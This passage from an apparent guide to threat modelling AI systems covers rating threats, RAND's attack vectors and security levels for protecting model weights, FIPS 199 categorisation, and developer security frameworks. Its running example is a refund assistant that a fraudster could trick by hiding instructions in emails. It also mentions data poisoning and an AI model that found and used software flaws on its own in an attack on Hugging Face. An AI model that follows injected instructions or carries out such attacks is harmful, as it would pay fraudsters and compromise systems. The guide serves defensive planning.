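These ratings are guesses, and each should have its reason beside it. Rating a threat again with a proposed safeguard in place also helps. If the retailer capped refunds at £1,000 a day and noticed the fraud within a week, the gang could take at most £7,000. The impact would fall from severe to minor and the rating from high to low. The lower rating gives the planner a reason to include the cap in the concept, but it holds only if someone notices the fraud within a week.

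Planners shouldn't copy ratings from another system, because a threat's rating can depend on how much access the attacker needs. In token wasting, for example, an attacker makes a model process useless text at the owner's expense. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, scores this threat higher in a scenario where the attacker needs no special access than in the general case, where the attacker needs high-level access. The refund assistant accepts email from anyone, so the higher score would be the better guide.

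### How RAND's experts scored 38 attack vectors

Most organisations have some experience of fraud but very little of attacks by states, so their records are a poor guide to how likely state attacks are to succeed. RAND instead consulted experts for its study of stolen model weights, which lists 38 attack vectors in nine groups, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It included a vector if there was evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to secret cases.

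The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each operational capacity, from OC1 for amateurs to OC5 for the top operations of the most capable states. RAND showed them draft scores, collected objections and held workshops where they could debate the scores. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. The published scores are a rough midpoint of the experts' opinions rather than a calculated average, and RAND disregarded estimates that known cases contradicted.

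A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the RAND scores:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacking software that lacks an available update | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
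| Making a model run harmful code through a prompt | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an accomplice hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Working out a model's parameters from its answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with only widely available security measures. For vectors that bypass a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the company has that defence. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief doesn't get them. The score also takes into account whether the attacker would be willing to take the risk. It is less clear which attacker the score describes, because a note to the table refers to an arbitrary actor in the category, whereas the accompanying explanation refers to the actor most capable of that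 attack.

RAND states that eight vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, but nine rows of its table fit that description. They include side-channel attacks (which pick up signals such as a computer's radio emissions), armed break-ins and placing an accomplice on the staff. "Infeasible" is a strong word here, because the score allows a chance of up to 20%.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, such as stolen passwords and software flaws. They differed widely about physical access, supply chains, spying through people and signal interception. They disagreed especially about side-channel attacks and about who has a ready supply of unknown software flaws. Most agreed that nobody could be confident of the scores for attacks specific to AI.

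A later RAND study gives another reason for caution. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had experts assess 44 vectors for stealing know-how, most of them from the earlier list. Attacks through the open-source software a company builds on scored highly even for OC1, although the similar vector had scored 1 in the study of weights. Some of the difference may come from the asset, since know-how exists in many more places than weights do. The scoring method also changed, with the later study combining experts' yes-or-no answers and converting them into a five-point scale. A high score there may mean that most experts thought an attack possible, rather than that it would usually succeed.

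For the refund assistant, the list of vectors is more useful than the scores. The planner can use it as a reminder to consider bribed staff, forgotten copies of data and suppliers with access to information. But RAND left out data poisoning and most prompt injection, which are among the retailer's main concerns, because they are unlikely to help a thief steal weights. The scores also date from 2024, and RAND did not include the search for unknown software flaws among the vectors it expected to change very rapidly. By July 2026, an AI model had found and used such flaws by itself in the attack on Hugging Face.

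### When attackers keep trying

A low chance of success for one attempt can become a high chance over many. Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 20, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The estimate for the fraudster's 200 emails used the same formula.

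Attempts are independent if knowing the result of one does not help predict the next, but real attempts often share a cause. If there is a 5% chance that the payment software contains a flaw that anyone who tries can exploit, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is still 5%, because they all succeed or all fail together. The probability of success may also change as attackers learn from their failures or the retailer blocks attacks it notices. Planners should therefore ask what could make the attempts fail together before they rely on the 64%.

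A RAND score of 1 covers any probability up to 20%, so a planner who expects many attempts needs a narrower estimate. By the same formula, a 1% chance per attempt becomes 18% over twenty independent attempts, while a 20% chance becomes almost 99%.

### Why multiplying scores misleads

Some organisations score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. This is a problem because the scores are ordinal. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

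Suppose the likelihood scores represent 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% a year, and the impact scores represent losses of £100, £1,000, £10,000, £100,000 and £1 million. Multiplication can then put two threats in the wrong order:

| | Likelihood | Impact | Product of scores | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat A | 4 (70%) | 3 (£10,000) | 12 | £7,000 |
| Threat B | 2 (30%) | 5 (£1 million) | 10 | £300,000 |

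Threat A has the higher product, although the expected loss from threat B is more than forty times as large. The ranking is wrong because each step up the impact scale multiplies the loss by ten but raises the score by only one. A matrix that the organisation fills in by hand avoids the multiplication, but it still puts very different threats in the same cell. For the retailer, losses of £100,000 and £10 million both count as severe.

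One remedy is to replace the scores with ranges. The planner estimates the lowest and highest plausible values for the number of incidents and the loss from each, and states how confident they are that the true values fall within those ranges. A Monte Carlo simulation can then draw random values from the ranges many times and record the total loss each time. Von der Assen and colleagues did this for the law firm with 100,000 draws. For lost customers, the experts estimated up to five incidents in ten years, each costing between 100,000 and 500,000 Swiss francs, with 90% confidence in both ranges. The simulation gave a middle estimate of about 1.8 million francs and a pessimistic one of about 2.7 million.

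The pessimistic figure looks too high. Five incidents at 500,000 francs each, the top of both ranges, would cost 2.5 million, yet losses are supposed to exceed the pessimistic figure about one time in five. Either the simulation used much wider ranges than the experts gave, or it contained an error. The tool also reported the middle estimate as 1,822,151 francs, which implies far more precision than a guess can have. Ranges convey uncertainty better than single scores, but somebody still has to check the result with simple arithmetic.

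Records of past attacks could in principle replace some of the guesswork. Hasan and colleagues score threats by how often attackers have used each technique. This method suits banks, which have a long record of attacks, better than a new kind of AI system, which has hardly any record. It also gives more weight to techniques that victims notice and report.

The simplest alternative is for the planners to rank the threats by comparing them in pairs and asking which of the two they would rather prevent. Ranking needs no calculation or invented numbers, and it is often enough to decide which threats should change the concept. It cannot show whether the top threat is acceptable, or whether many small threats add up to something worse. Planners can answer those questions by estimating ranges for the few threats on which a decision depends. For the refund assistant, they would start with bulk refunds,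 because that estimate determines whether the assistant should be able to pay without approval.

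## Classifying the system by the harm a compromise would do

The rated list shows the refund assistant's planners which threats to deal with first. The designers also need to know how strongly to protect the system as a whole. They can base that decision on how much harm a compromise would do, whoever caused it.

US federal agencies have used this method since 2004 under the FIPS 199 standard, which covers federal information and systems except classified information and national security systems. NIST, which issued the standard, also invites private operators of critical infrastructure to consider it, and a retailer can use it too.

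### Rating each kind of information

The method starts from information types, such as medical or financial records. For each type, the agency judges how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause.

| Impact | Adverse effect | The organisation's work | Harm to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | It performs its main functions noticeably less well | Minor |
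| Moderate | Serious | It performs its main functions significantly less well | Significant, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | It cannot perform one or more of its main functions | Severe, including deaths or life-threatening injuries |

FIPS 199 grades financial loss as minor, significant or major but gives no amounts, so each organisation has to set its own. The retailer can reuse the thresholds from its risk matrix.

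The three ratings make up the security category (SC) of the information type. For customers' complaints, it might be:

SC complaints = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, LOW), (availability, LOW)}

For public information, an agency can enter "not applicable" for confidentiality. It can't do this for integrity or availability.

In SP 800-60, a companion guide from 2008, NIST divides the work into four steps:

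1. List every information type that the system takes in, stores, processes or puts out.
2. Give each type provisional ratings, either from a catalogue in the guide's second volume or directly from the FIPS 199 definitions.
3. Adjust the ratings to the organisation's circumstances and record the reasons.
4. Combine them into a category for the system.

NIST says agencies should make a first attempt at categorizing a system early in its development, because the security requirements follow from the category. This suits the concept stage, when planners can take most of the information types from the asset register.

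### Combining the ratings

The fourth step applies the high-water mark twice. For each objective, the system takes the highest rating found among its information types. A second standard, FIPS 200, then takes the highest of those three ratings as the overall impact level. With low < moderate < high, and *r*(*t*, *o*) as the rating of information type *t* for objective *o*:

- the system's rating for objective *o* is the maximum of *r*(*t*, *o*) over all types *t*;
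- the overall impact level is the maximum of the system's three ratings.

Here is a small version for the refund assistant:

| Information type | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Returns policy | Not applicable | Moderate | Low |
| Refund orders sent to the payment company | Low | High | Low |
| **System** | **Moderate** | **High** | **Low** |

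SC refund assistant = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, LOW)}

The overall impact level is therefore high. This level determines which of three control baselines applies. Each baseline is a starting set of safeguards from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. The organisation then tailors the baseline by adding or removing safeguards to fit the system.

Even a system that holds only public information gets at least a low confidentiality rating, because its own settings and internal files need protection.

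In this example, the overall level is high only because of the refund orders. The daily cap of £1,000 would lower their rating if it still worked after an attacker took over the assistant. If the payment company enforces the cap and the assistant's key can't change it, the refund orders' integrity rating would fall to low and the overall level to moderate. If the assistant's own software enforces the cap, the attacker might switch it off, so the rating should stay high.

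### What a threat model adds

An agency can complete all four steps without naming an attacker. NIST explains that FIPS 199 bases the category on the size of the expected harm, not the probability of a compromise. Planners therefore shouldn't lower a rating because an attack seems unlikely. The retailer rated the chance that a spy inside the model supplier would steal its complaints as "rare", but the complaints keep their moderate confidentiality rating. Likelihood matters later, when the retailer assesses its risks and tailors the baseline.

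A threat model is still useful because it can uncover harms that a planner would miss by only looking up information types. For example, the returns policy gets a moderate integrity rating only after the planner writes down the threat that the assistant could repeat a forged line to thousands of customers. The planner might also have left "refund orders" off the list without asking what an attacker could make the assistant do.

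The harm can also depend on who would want the information. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), an early working draft of a revised SP 800-60, describes three lists with the same fields, such as name, address and phone number. The lists cover newsletter subscribers, applicants for retirement benefits and undercover police officers. A catalogue entry for "contact details" would give all three the same rating. A planner who has listed likely attackers would see that criminals might be willing to kill someone to get the list of officers.

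SP 800-60 recommends reviewing the security category at least every three years and after significant changes, and mentions elevated or targeted threat activity as another possible trigger. Giving an AI system a new tool should count as a significant change even if the system stores no new data.

### National security systems and secrecy markings

The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) sets rules for US military, intelligence and other national security systems. Its *Security Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2014) applies the high-water mark across information types, but not across confidentiality, integrity and availability. A system rated moderate, high and low for these three objectives keeps all three ratings, and each rating determines its own safeguards. CNSS argues that this matches safeguards to needs more closely and reduces later tailoring.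 A new edition, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems*, followed in July 2022, and CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025) still lists the instruction among current defence policies.

CNSS also assumes particular attackers when it chooses safeguards, but not when it rates impact. In its 2014 baselines, it assumes that there are hostile insiders, and that skilled, persistent outsiders are targeting the systems and may already be inside. Because some missions involve losses, CNSS rates harm as moderate or high only if it exceeds the losses expected in the mission.

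The UK government gives information a secrecy marking of OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET, mainly according to the damage its disclosure would do and the capability of the attackers it needs protection from. The marking stays with the information when someone copies it to another system. It gives designers little help with integrity or availability, so a team that knows only that its data are OFFICIAL still has to work out how much harm a false record or a day offline would do.

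A marking can nevertheless set a minimum for one of the three ratings. US agencies label some sensitive but unclassified material "controlled unclassified information". According to guidance quoted in NIST's 2024 draft, agencies should protect this material at the moderate confidentiality level or above. They still have to rate integrity and availability separately.

### Weights trained on harmless records

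Suppose a transport agency trains a model on ten million journey records. Each record shows only that a numbered card passed through a gate at a certain time, so the agency reasonably rates its confidentiality as low. Together, the records show where each cardholder lives, works and worships. The high-water mark does not account for this, because it takes the highest individual rating and every record is rated low.

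In a July 2004 bulletin, NIST said that a system's category depends partly on its "aggregate information content", and the 2024 draft lists aggregation among the factors to consider before assigning a category. There is no formula for how many low ratings add up to a moderate one, so somebody has to make that judgement and record the reason.

Model weights make the judgement harder. They may have memorised some of the journeys, and a working model is also worth stealing for its own sake. A category based only on the training records ignores that value. It is better to list the weights as an information type of their own and ask what would happen if someone copied, altered or deleted them. The agency might decide on:

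SC journey-model weights = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, LOW)}

Availability is low here because the agency keeps a backup. For a developer of frontier models, confidentiality would probably be high.

The catalogue in SP 800-60's second volume has no information type for model weights. NIST based the catalogue on a 2007 description of what the US government does, so it sorts information by the government activity it supports. The closest types are probably those for research and development and for system development. Their provisional ratings suit ordinary research results and software projects, so a planner who used them would miss both the records the model has memorised and the value of the trained model. NIST allows agencies to add types for information that doesn't fit the listed ones.

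The next version may not fill the gap, because the new list of types proposed in 2024 draws only on a 2013 description of government activities and the national register of controlled unclassified information. The draft also leaves out provisional ratings, which NIST intends to publish with the final version.

### Trivial data and powerful tools

Suppose an office plans an assistant that books meeting rooms. The only data it holds is a room timetable, which rates low for all three objectives. But to find a time that suits everyone, the assistant can read every employee's calendar and mailbox, including those of the legal department. A quick categorisation would put the system in the lowest category, even though an attacker who took control of it could read confidential legal advice.

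Three features of the method contribute to this mistake:

- FIPS 199 categorises information and leaves out the programs that handle it. In a footnote to the standard, NIST acknowledges that running programs also need protection, but assumes for simplicity that the information types already represent the worst case.
- SP 800-60 draws a boundary around each system and excludes connected systems that have their own security approval. The mail server has its own approval, so its contents do not count towards the assistant's category.
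- Passwords and keys need as much protection as the most sensitive user information that the system itself processes. On a strict reading, the assistant's key to every mailbox could need no more protection than the timetable.

The emails should be on the list once the assistant reads them, because the first step includes everything a system takes in. But planners tend to describe what the assistant will normally read, such as a few messages about meetings, even though an attacker can use all the access the assistant has been given.

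CNSS has a better rule for controlled interfaces, which are devices that govern what passes between two systems. Such a device may hold almost no information, so CNSS says that its category should reflect the information it protects on the connected systems. An assistant with tools is in much the same position.

Planners can apply the same idea within FIPS 199 by setting confidentiality according to the most sensitive information the assistant is allowed to read, and integrity according to the most harmful command it is allowed to send. Commands fit the method because they are system outputs, so the refund assistant's table has a row for refund orders. NIST's 2024 draft partly supports this approach by listing critical functions and interconnected systems among the factors that can affect a system's category.

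The room-booking assistant would then have a moderate or high rating for confidentiality. That seems excessive for a booking tool, so the planners should ask why it needs access to the mailboxes. If it can see only whether each person is free or busy, a low rating may be right.

### A public model that must stay unaltered

A health agency publishes the weights of a model that ambulance services use to decide which emergency calls are most urgent. Anyone may download them, so confidentiality doesn't apply. If an attacker altered the published file, services could install the altered version and patients could die. Losing the download page for a few days would do little harm, because each service runs its own copy.

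SC published weights = {(confidentiality, NOT APPLICABLE), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, LOW)}

A secrecy marking would be misleading here, because a file that needs no marking can look as if it needs no protection. FIPS 199 gives the right result for the weights, but the system's overall level is high, so it requires strict safeguards for confidentiality as well as integrity. The agency can remove some of these safeguards through tailoring, but has to justify each change. Under the CNSS method, the system would stay at low for confidentiality, high for integrity and low for availability, and only the integrity safeguards would be strict.

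The agency should keep the confidentiality safeguards for secrets that protect the model's integrity. For example, it might sign each release with a secret key so that ambulance services can check where the file came from. A thief with that key could sign an altered model that would pass the check. FIPS 199 has a similar example, in which a power plant's sensor data need no secrecy but have high ratings for integrity and availability. The plant's managers raise the control system's confidentiality rating from low to moderate because disclosing information about the system itself could do more harm than a low rating covers.

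The agency's category covers the original file and the computers that distribute it. Each ambulance service has to categorise its own system, including its copy of the model. The availability rating would probably be high there, because the service needs the model to answer calls.

### The argument over the high-water mark

Critics object that a single overall level discards too much information. Three objectives with three possible ratings each give 27 combinations. The 19 with at least one high rating all become "high" overall, seven become "moderate" and one stays "low". Real systems aren't spread evenly across the combinations, but the count shows how easily one rating can determine the whole baseline.

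An organisation that over-protects a system wastes money it could spend on protecting others, and NIST warns that such mistakes add up across an agency. The rule also gives teams a reason to under-rate. If integrity is the only high rating, a team that argues it down to moderate avoids the entire high baseline, including safeguards for the other two objectives. CNSS also forbids managers from changing a category to get stricter or looser safeguards. They must instead adjust the safeguards through tailoring and record their reasons. It is unclear how often teams under-rate systems to avoid safeguards, since neither CNSS nor NIST gives figures.

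The usual defence of the high-water mark is that attackers look for the weakest part. If the refund assistant's complaints and refund orders are on the same server, and each is protected only according to its own contents, an attacker can break in through the weaker protection on the complaints and then send refund orders. This is a good argument for taking the highest rating among the information types, which CNSS also does.

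It is a weaker argument for taking the highest of the three objectives. Keeping backups in a second city improves availability but doesn't prevent data theft, so a high confidentiality rating doesn't justify paying for them. However, the objectives are not fully independent. An attacker who can alter a system's software can usually make it leak data, so strong confidentiality needs reasonably strong integrity. CNSS's approach works best if someone checks for such dependencies, as the managers did in the power plant example.

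Planners can also split the system so that only the high-impact part needs the higher category. The retailer could have a small program on its own server send the refund orders and accept only valid requests, then give the system that handles complaints a lower category. If an attacker who controls the complaints system could break through that separation, the two systems should share a category.

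An early threat model should record all three ratings with the overall level beside them. A one-line entry such as "High, because of the integrity of refund orders" lets a designer see which safeguards matter and which change to the concept would lower the level.

### NIST's unfinished guidance for AI

NIST is preparing overlays for AI systems. An overlay changes and adds to the general safeguards to adapt them to a particular kind of system. The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until 20 October 2026, when it became COSIS because an executive order had directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists five planned use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

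The most detailed text so far is an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST released in January 2026 for a workshop. It assumes that the AI system has a moderate impact level under FIPS 199 and that the organisation has already put the moderate baseline in place, to which the overlay adds what AI requires. NIST started from the attacks in its 2025 taxonomy, matched them to safeguards in SP 800-53, and adapted those safeguards to two examples, predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants. The outline extends the rule of least privilege to models and data pipelines as well as people. NIST also plans AI-specific advice on an existing safeguard that requires developers to model threats.

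The moderate-impact assumption saves NIST from writing three versions of each overlay, but it can't replace categorisation. A team with a high-impact system would start from too weak a baseline, and a team with a low-impact system might assume it had safeguards it never installed. One of the outline's examples, a model that predicts failures, may not fit the assumption because it could use sensor data like the power plant's, which had a high integrity rating. NIST describes the assumption as provisional and has asked for alternatives.

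The work is also late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the date to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026, but in October 2026 the project page still listed nothing after the outline. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The volumes on generative AI and agents, which matter most for the refund assistant, come after the one on predictive AI. Their content may depend on a new agent-focused draft of the attack taxonomy, which NIST published on 9 November 2026 and opened for comment until 18 December.

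NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), formerly the Cyber AI Profile and now the Cyber SI Profile, describes what the security outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework mean for AI. One such outcome is knowing which assets an organisation has. An organisation can use the profile to check its security programme for gaps, but must still categorise each system separately. NIST planned to publish a fuller public draft in 2026. It held three online sessions in April and May to discuss changes, and its *Cyber SI Profile* page lists the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

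## Setting a security level by the attacker to be withstood

A FIPS 199 category depends only on how much harm a compromise would do. The model that ranks ambulance calls gets the same high integrity rating whether its most likely attacker is a bored student or a foreign intelligence service, although defences that stop the student may barely slow the intelligence service. In the second method of classification, planners choose the strongest attacker the system must withstand and then take the level of protection designed for that attacker.

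The best-known security levels for AI come from RAND's 2024 study of model weight theft. The study defines five levels, one for each category of attacker operational capacity from OC1 to OC5.

### What each level adds

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training | All but the most trivial attackers |
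| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, rewards for reporting flaws | Insiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Approval by several people for sensitive actions, software that makes weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme | Operations by capable states |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups (OC4) | Isolated storage for weights, limits on output built into hardware, vetting of investors | Top-priority state operations |
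| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources | RAND judged it unachievable in 2024 |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND's benchmark for each level lists the minimum measures it would expect a system at that level to have. RAND assigned most measures to levels using its experts' feasibility scores. A defence against an attack goes into the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of carrying it out. For example, getting an accomplice hired passed that threshold only for OC4 and OC5, so by this rule the defences against it start at SL4. A crime syndicate that tried it against an SL3 company would still have some chance of success.

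An organisation gets much of SL1 by using a modern cloud provider and configuring it properly. RAND advises against inventing security tools at this level, because such tools are more likely to create new weaknesses than to fix old ones. SL2 consists mainly of good industry practice applied everywhere. It also requires the organisation to track every copy of the weights. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks for an SL2 system, but doesn't count them among the attackers that SL2 should stop.

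At SL3, the organisation must assume that attackers already have some access it doesn't know about. An outsider who takes over an employee's laptop can do much of what the employee can, so defences against insiders also work against them. The organisation gives fewer people access to the weights and monitors its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

SL4 requires different engineering from the lower levels because RAND does not trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. One measure is confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this as the next important step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use.

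SL5 requires protection as strong as the US government gives its most secret intelligence. The weights stay on a network isolated from the outside world, except when they are serving users. Staff may have to leave a broken service offline because connecting a diagnostic device would be too dangerous. RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

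The benchmarks also call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stops 80% of attacks and the layers fail independently, 4% of attacks get through two layers (0.2²) and 0.16% get through four (0.2⁴). Real layers often share a weakness, such as an administrator who can switch off three of them, so planners should ask what could defeat several at once.

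### What a level does not promise

RAND's study covers only the theft of weights. It leaves out attacks on a model's integrity and availability, and misuse through normal access. A retailer could meet the whole SL3 benchmark and still have a refund assistant that pays a fraudster who hides instructions in an email. The levels are also of no use for a model whose weights anyone may download.

RAND describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and expects them to need correction. They date from 2024, and tests on the Zero Energy network suggest that AI has since brought some skilled attacks within an amateur's budget. The definition of SL2 has not changed, because it refers to an attacker with certain means, but the measures listed in 2024 may no longer be enough to stop that attacker. Planners should therefore set the target as an attacker and a date,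 for example "OC2 as of launch in early 2028", and treat the list as a minimum.

### The older levels in IEC 62443

Engineers who protect factories, power plants and water systems already use levels of this kind. IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control systems, has four levels, plus a level 0 with no specific requirements:

| IEC level | Protects against | Attacker's resources | Attacker's skills | Attacker's motivation |
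|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations | – | – | – |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks by simple means | Low | General | Low |
| 3 | Deliberate attacks by sophisticated means | Moderate | Specific to industrial systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Deliberate attacks by sophisticated means | Extensive | Specific to industrial systems | High |

Both schemes define a level by what the attacker has. RAND gives rough figures for people, time and money, whereas IEC 62443 uses words such as "moderate". IEC 62443 also includes motivation in the definition. RAND includes it only indirectly, because a state's highest-priority operations are the ones it most wants to succeed. The level numbers don't match either, since level 4 is the top of the IEC scale but RAND's SL4 leaves out the most dangerous attackers. If the planned system will control machinery, a concept paper that says only "SL3" is ambiguous,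 so it should name the scheme.

IEC 62443 has two features that would also help planners of AI systems. First, engineers divide a plant into zones and set a level for each, so the safety controls can have a higher level than the office printers. Second, the standard distinguishes three kinds of level. The *target* level is what the owner wants, the *capability* level is what a component can provide if properly configured, and the *achieved* level is what the finished system provides. At concept stage an organisation can set only a target. It can then check whether the chips and buildings it plans to buy can meet that target, which is much easier than replacing them later.

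### Choosing the level

An organisation has to decide for itself which of RAND's levels it needs. The choice depends on the asset's value, the harm its theft would do, the attackers who would want it, and the expense and other drawbacks of the protection. These drawbacks include slower research, because staff wait for approvals and lose the use of convenient tools.

Suppose a drug company plans to train a model on fifteen years of its own laboratory results. Rivals would like to have it, and the company knows that some states steal drug research. It estimates that theft would cost it £30 million, and that competing models will catch up in three years. For those three years, its planners might make these guesses:

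| Target | Chance of theft | Expected loss | Cost of protection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND SL2 | 20% | £6 million | £1 million | £7 million |
| RAND SL3 | 5% | £1.5 million | £3 million | £4.5 million |
| RAND SL4 | 2% | £0.6 million | £15 million | £15.6 million |

Of the £3 million for SL3, £1.2 million is lost research time: 40 researchers, each costing £200,000 a year, work 5% more slowly for three years. SL3 has the lowest total. All the figures are invented, but the calculation shows how wrong the guesses would have to be to change the answer. If *L* is the loss from a theft in millions of pounds, SL4 becomes cheaper than SL3 when

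0.02*L* + 15 < 0.05*L* + 3,

which means a loss of more than £400 million. The planners don't need to know whether £30 million is exactly right.

This calculation includes only the company's own losses. If the model could also help someone make a poison, the people harmed would mostly be outsiders, and the company would have too little reason to pay for SL4. RAND makes a similar argument for shared levels, which is that each organisation can reasonably decide what is secure enough if only its own money is at stake, but not if a theft would endanger the public.

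The refund assistant doesn't fit any level neatly. The retailer rents its model, so protecting the weights is the supplier's concern. The likely attackers are "OC2, plus insiders". RAND expects organisations to adapt the benchmarks, so the retailer could use the SL2 list and add the SL3 measures that deal with its own staff, such as requiring two people to approve any change to the refund limit. It would have little use for SL3's searches of the premises for hidden devices.

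### Different levels for weights and know-how

An organisation may need different security levels for different assets. In RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five "insight security levels" against the same five classes of attacker. They suggest a company might reasonably want level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

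Protecting know-how more strongly than the weights would make little sense, because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore start from an adequate security level for the weights and add measures to protect know-how.

The burden of protection is another reason to set the levels separately. The first two insight levels are close to ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds formal rules for classifying data, an insider-threat programme and a network divided into sections. Levels 4 and 5 may require shielded rooms, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Strict protection interferes with daily work more for know-how than for weights, because know-how is so widely spread. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not judge when strict protection is worthwhile. At concept stage, planners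 can add a target level to each row of the asset register and give a reason wherever two rows differ.

### How AI developers and the EU use attacker levels

An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a standard under which the company would check that a model was "highly protected against non-state attackers". According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had also committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind.

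The current text is version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry:

| What the model can do | Security recommended for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve its existing protections |
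| Replace the rare experts needed to make new ones | Roughly RAND SL4, depending on the likely attackers | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses of the model |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Roughly RAND SL4 | Research projects on extreme security, and closer monitoring of its own AI development |

SL4 is therefore Anthropic's recommendation for the industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone. Under the policy, a developer that is automating research also need not treat a rival company or a state as a threat to its weights if a credible safety regime binds that company or state. An international agreement could therefore lower the security level that developers need without any change to their systems.

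Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 also used RAND's scale. It recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 graded a model's dangerous capabilities as High or Critical and set out the kinds of security controls required, but did not use RAND's levels. A planner using a supplier's framework should check its date, since Anthropic alone published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

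The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, uses the same method without a fixed scale. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter must set a "Security Goal" for their most capable models, specifying which threat actors their protections are meant to stop. The goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects, and must take into account the model's current and expected capabilities. A March 2025 draft called for at least RAND's SL3, but the final text leaves the level to the developer. Models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download are exempt, since a thief would have little reason to steal them.

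### Why the top levels need a decision at concept stage

An organisation can move from SL1 to SL2 with its existing office and computers, but SL5 requires some protection to be built into the buildings and chips. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, has been working since March 2025 on what would be needed. Its participants include AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The group wants leading AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

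Version 0.1 of its standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, concentrates on the items that take longest to prepare:

- *An air-gapped network*, one with no connection to outside networks. It may link several sites, but only through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.
- *Weight enclaves*, smaller isolated areas for the systems that work directly with the weights. They run only approved and signed software. Each must be in a single building, and a physical limit on outgoing data should prevent theft even if other defences fail.
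- *Buildings* that follow parts of the US government's rules for rooms where staff handle secret intelligence, including shielding against radio signals and entrances that admit one person at a time.
- *Accelerators*, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, that can protect the weights even after an attacker has taken over the server around them.
- *People*, sorted into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the top level may enter the protected areas unescorted, and they must work in pairs.

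The chips may be the hardest item for a single company to obtain, because chipmakers need years to develop new security features. A customer can ask for better protection only while a chip is still being designed. Thiergart and colleagues found that in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the separation of memory still depends on the server's main processor. The threat models behind commercial chips also exclude physical attacks. Another gap is that operations that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, one approved program might copy some weights into shared memory, and another might include the contents of that memory in an error report.

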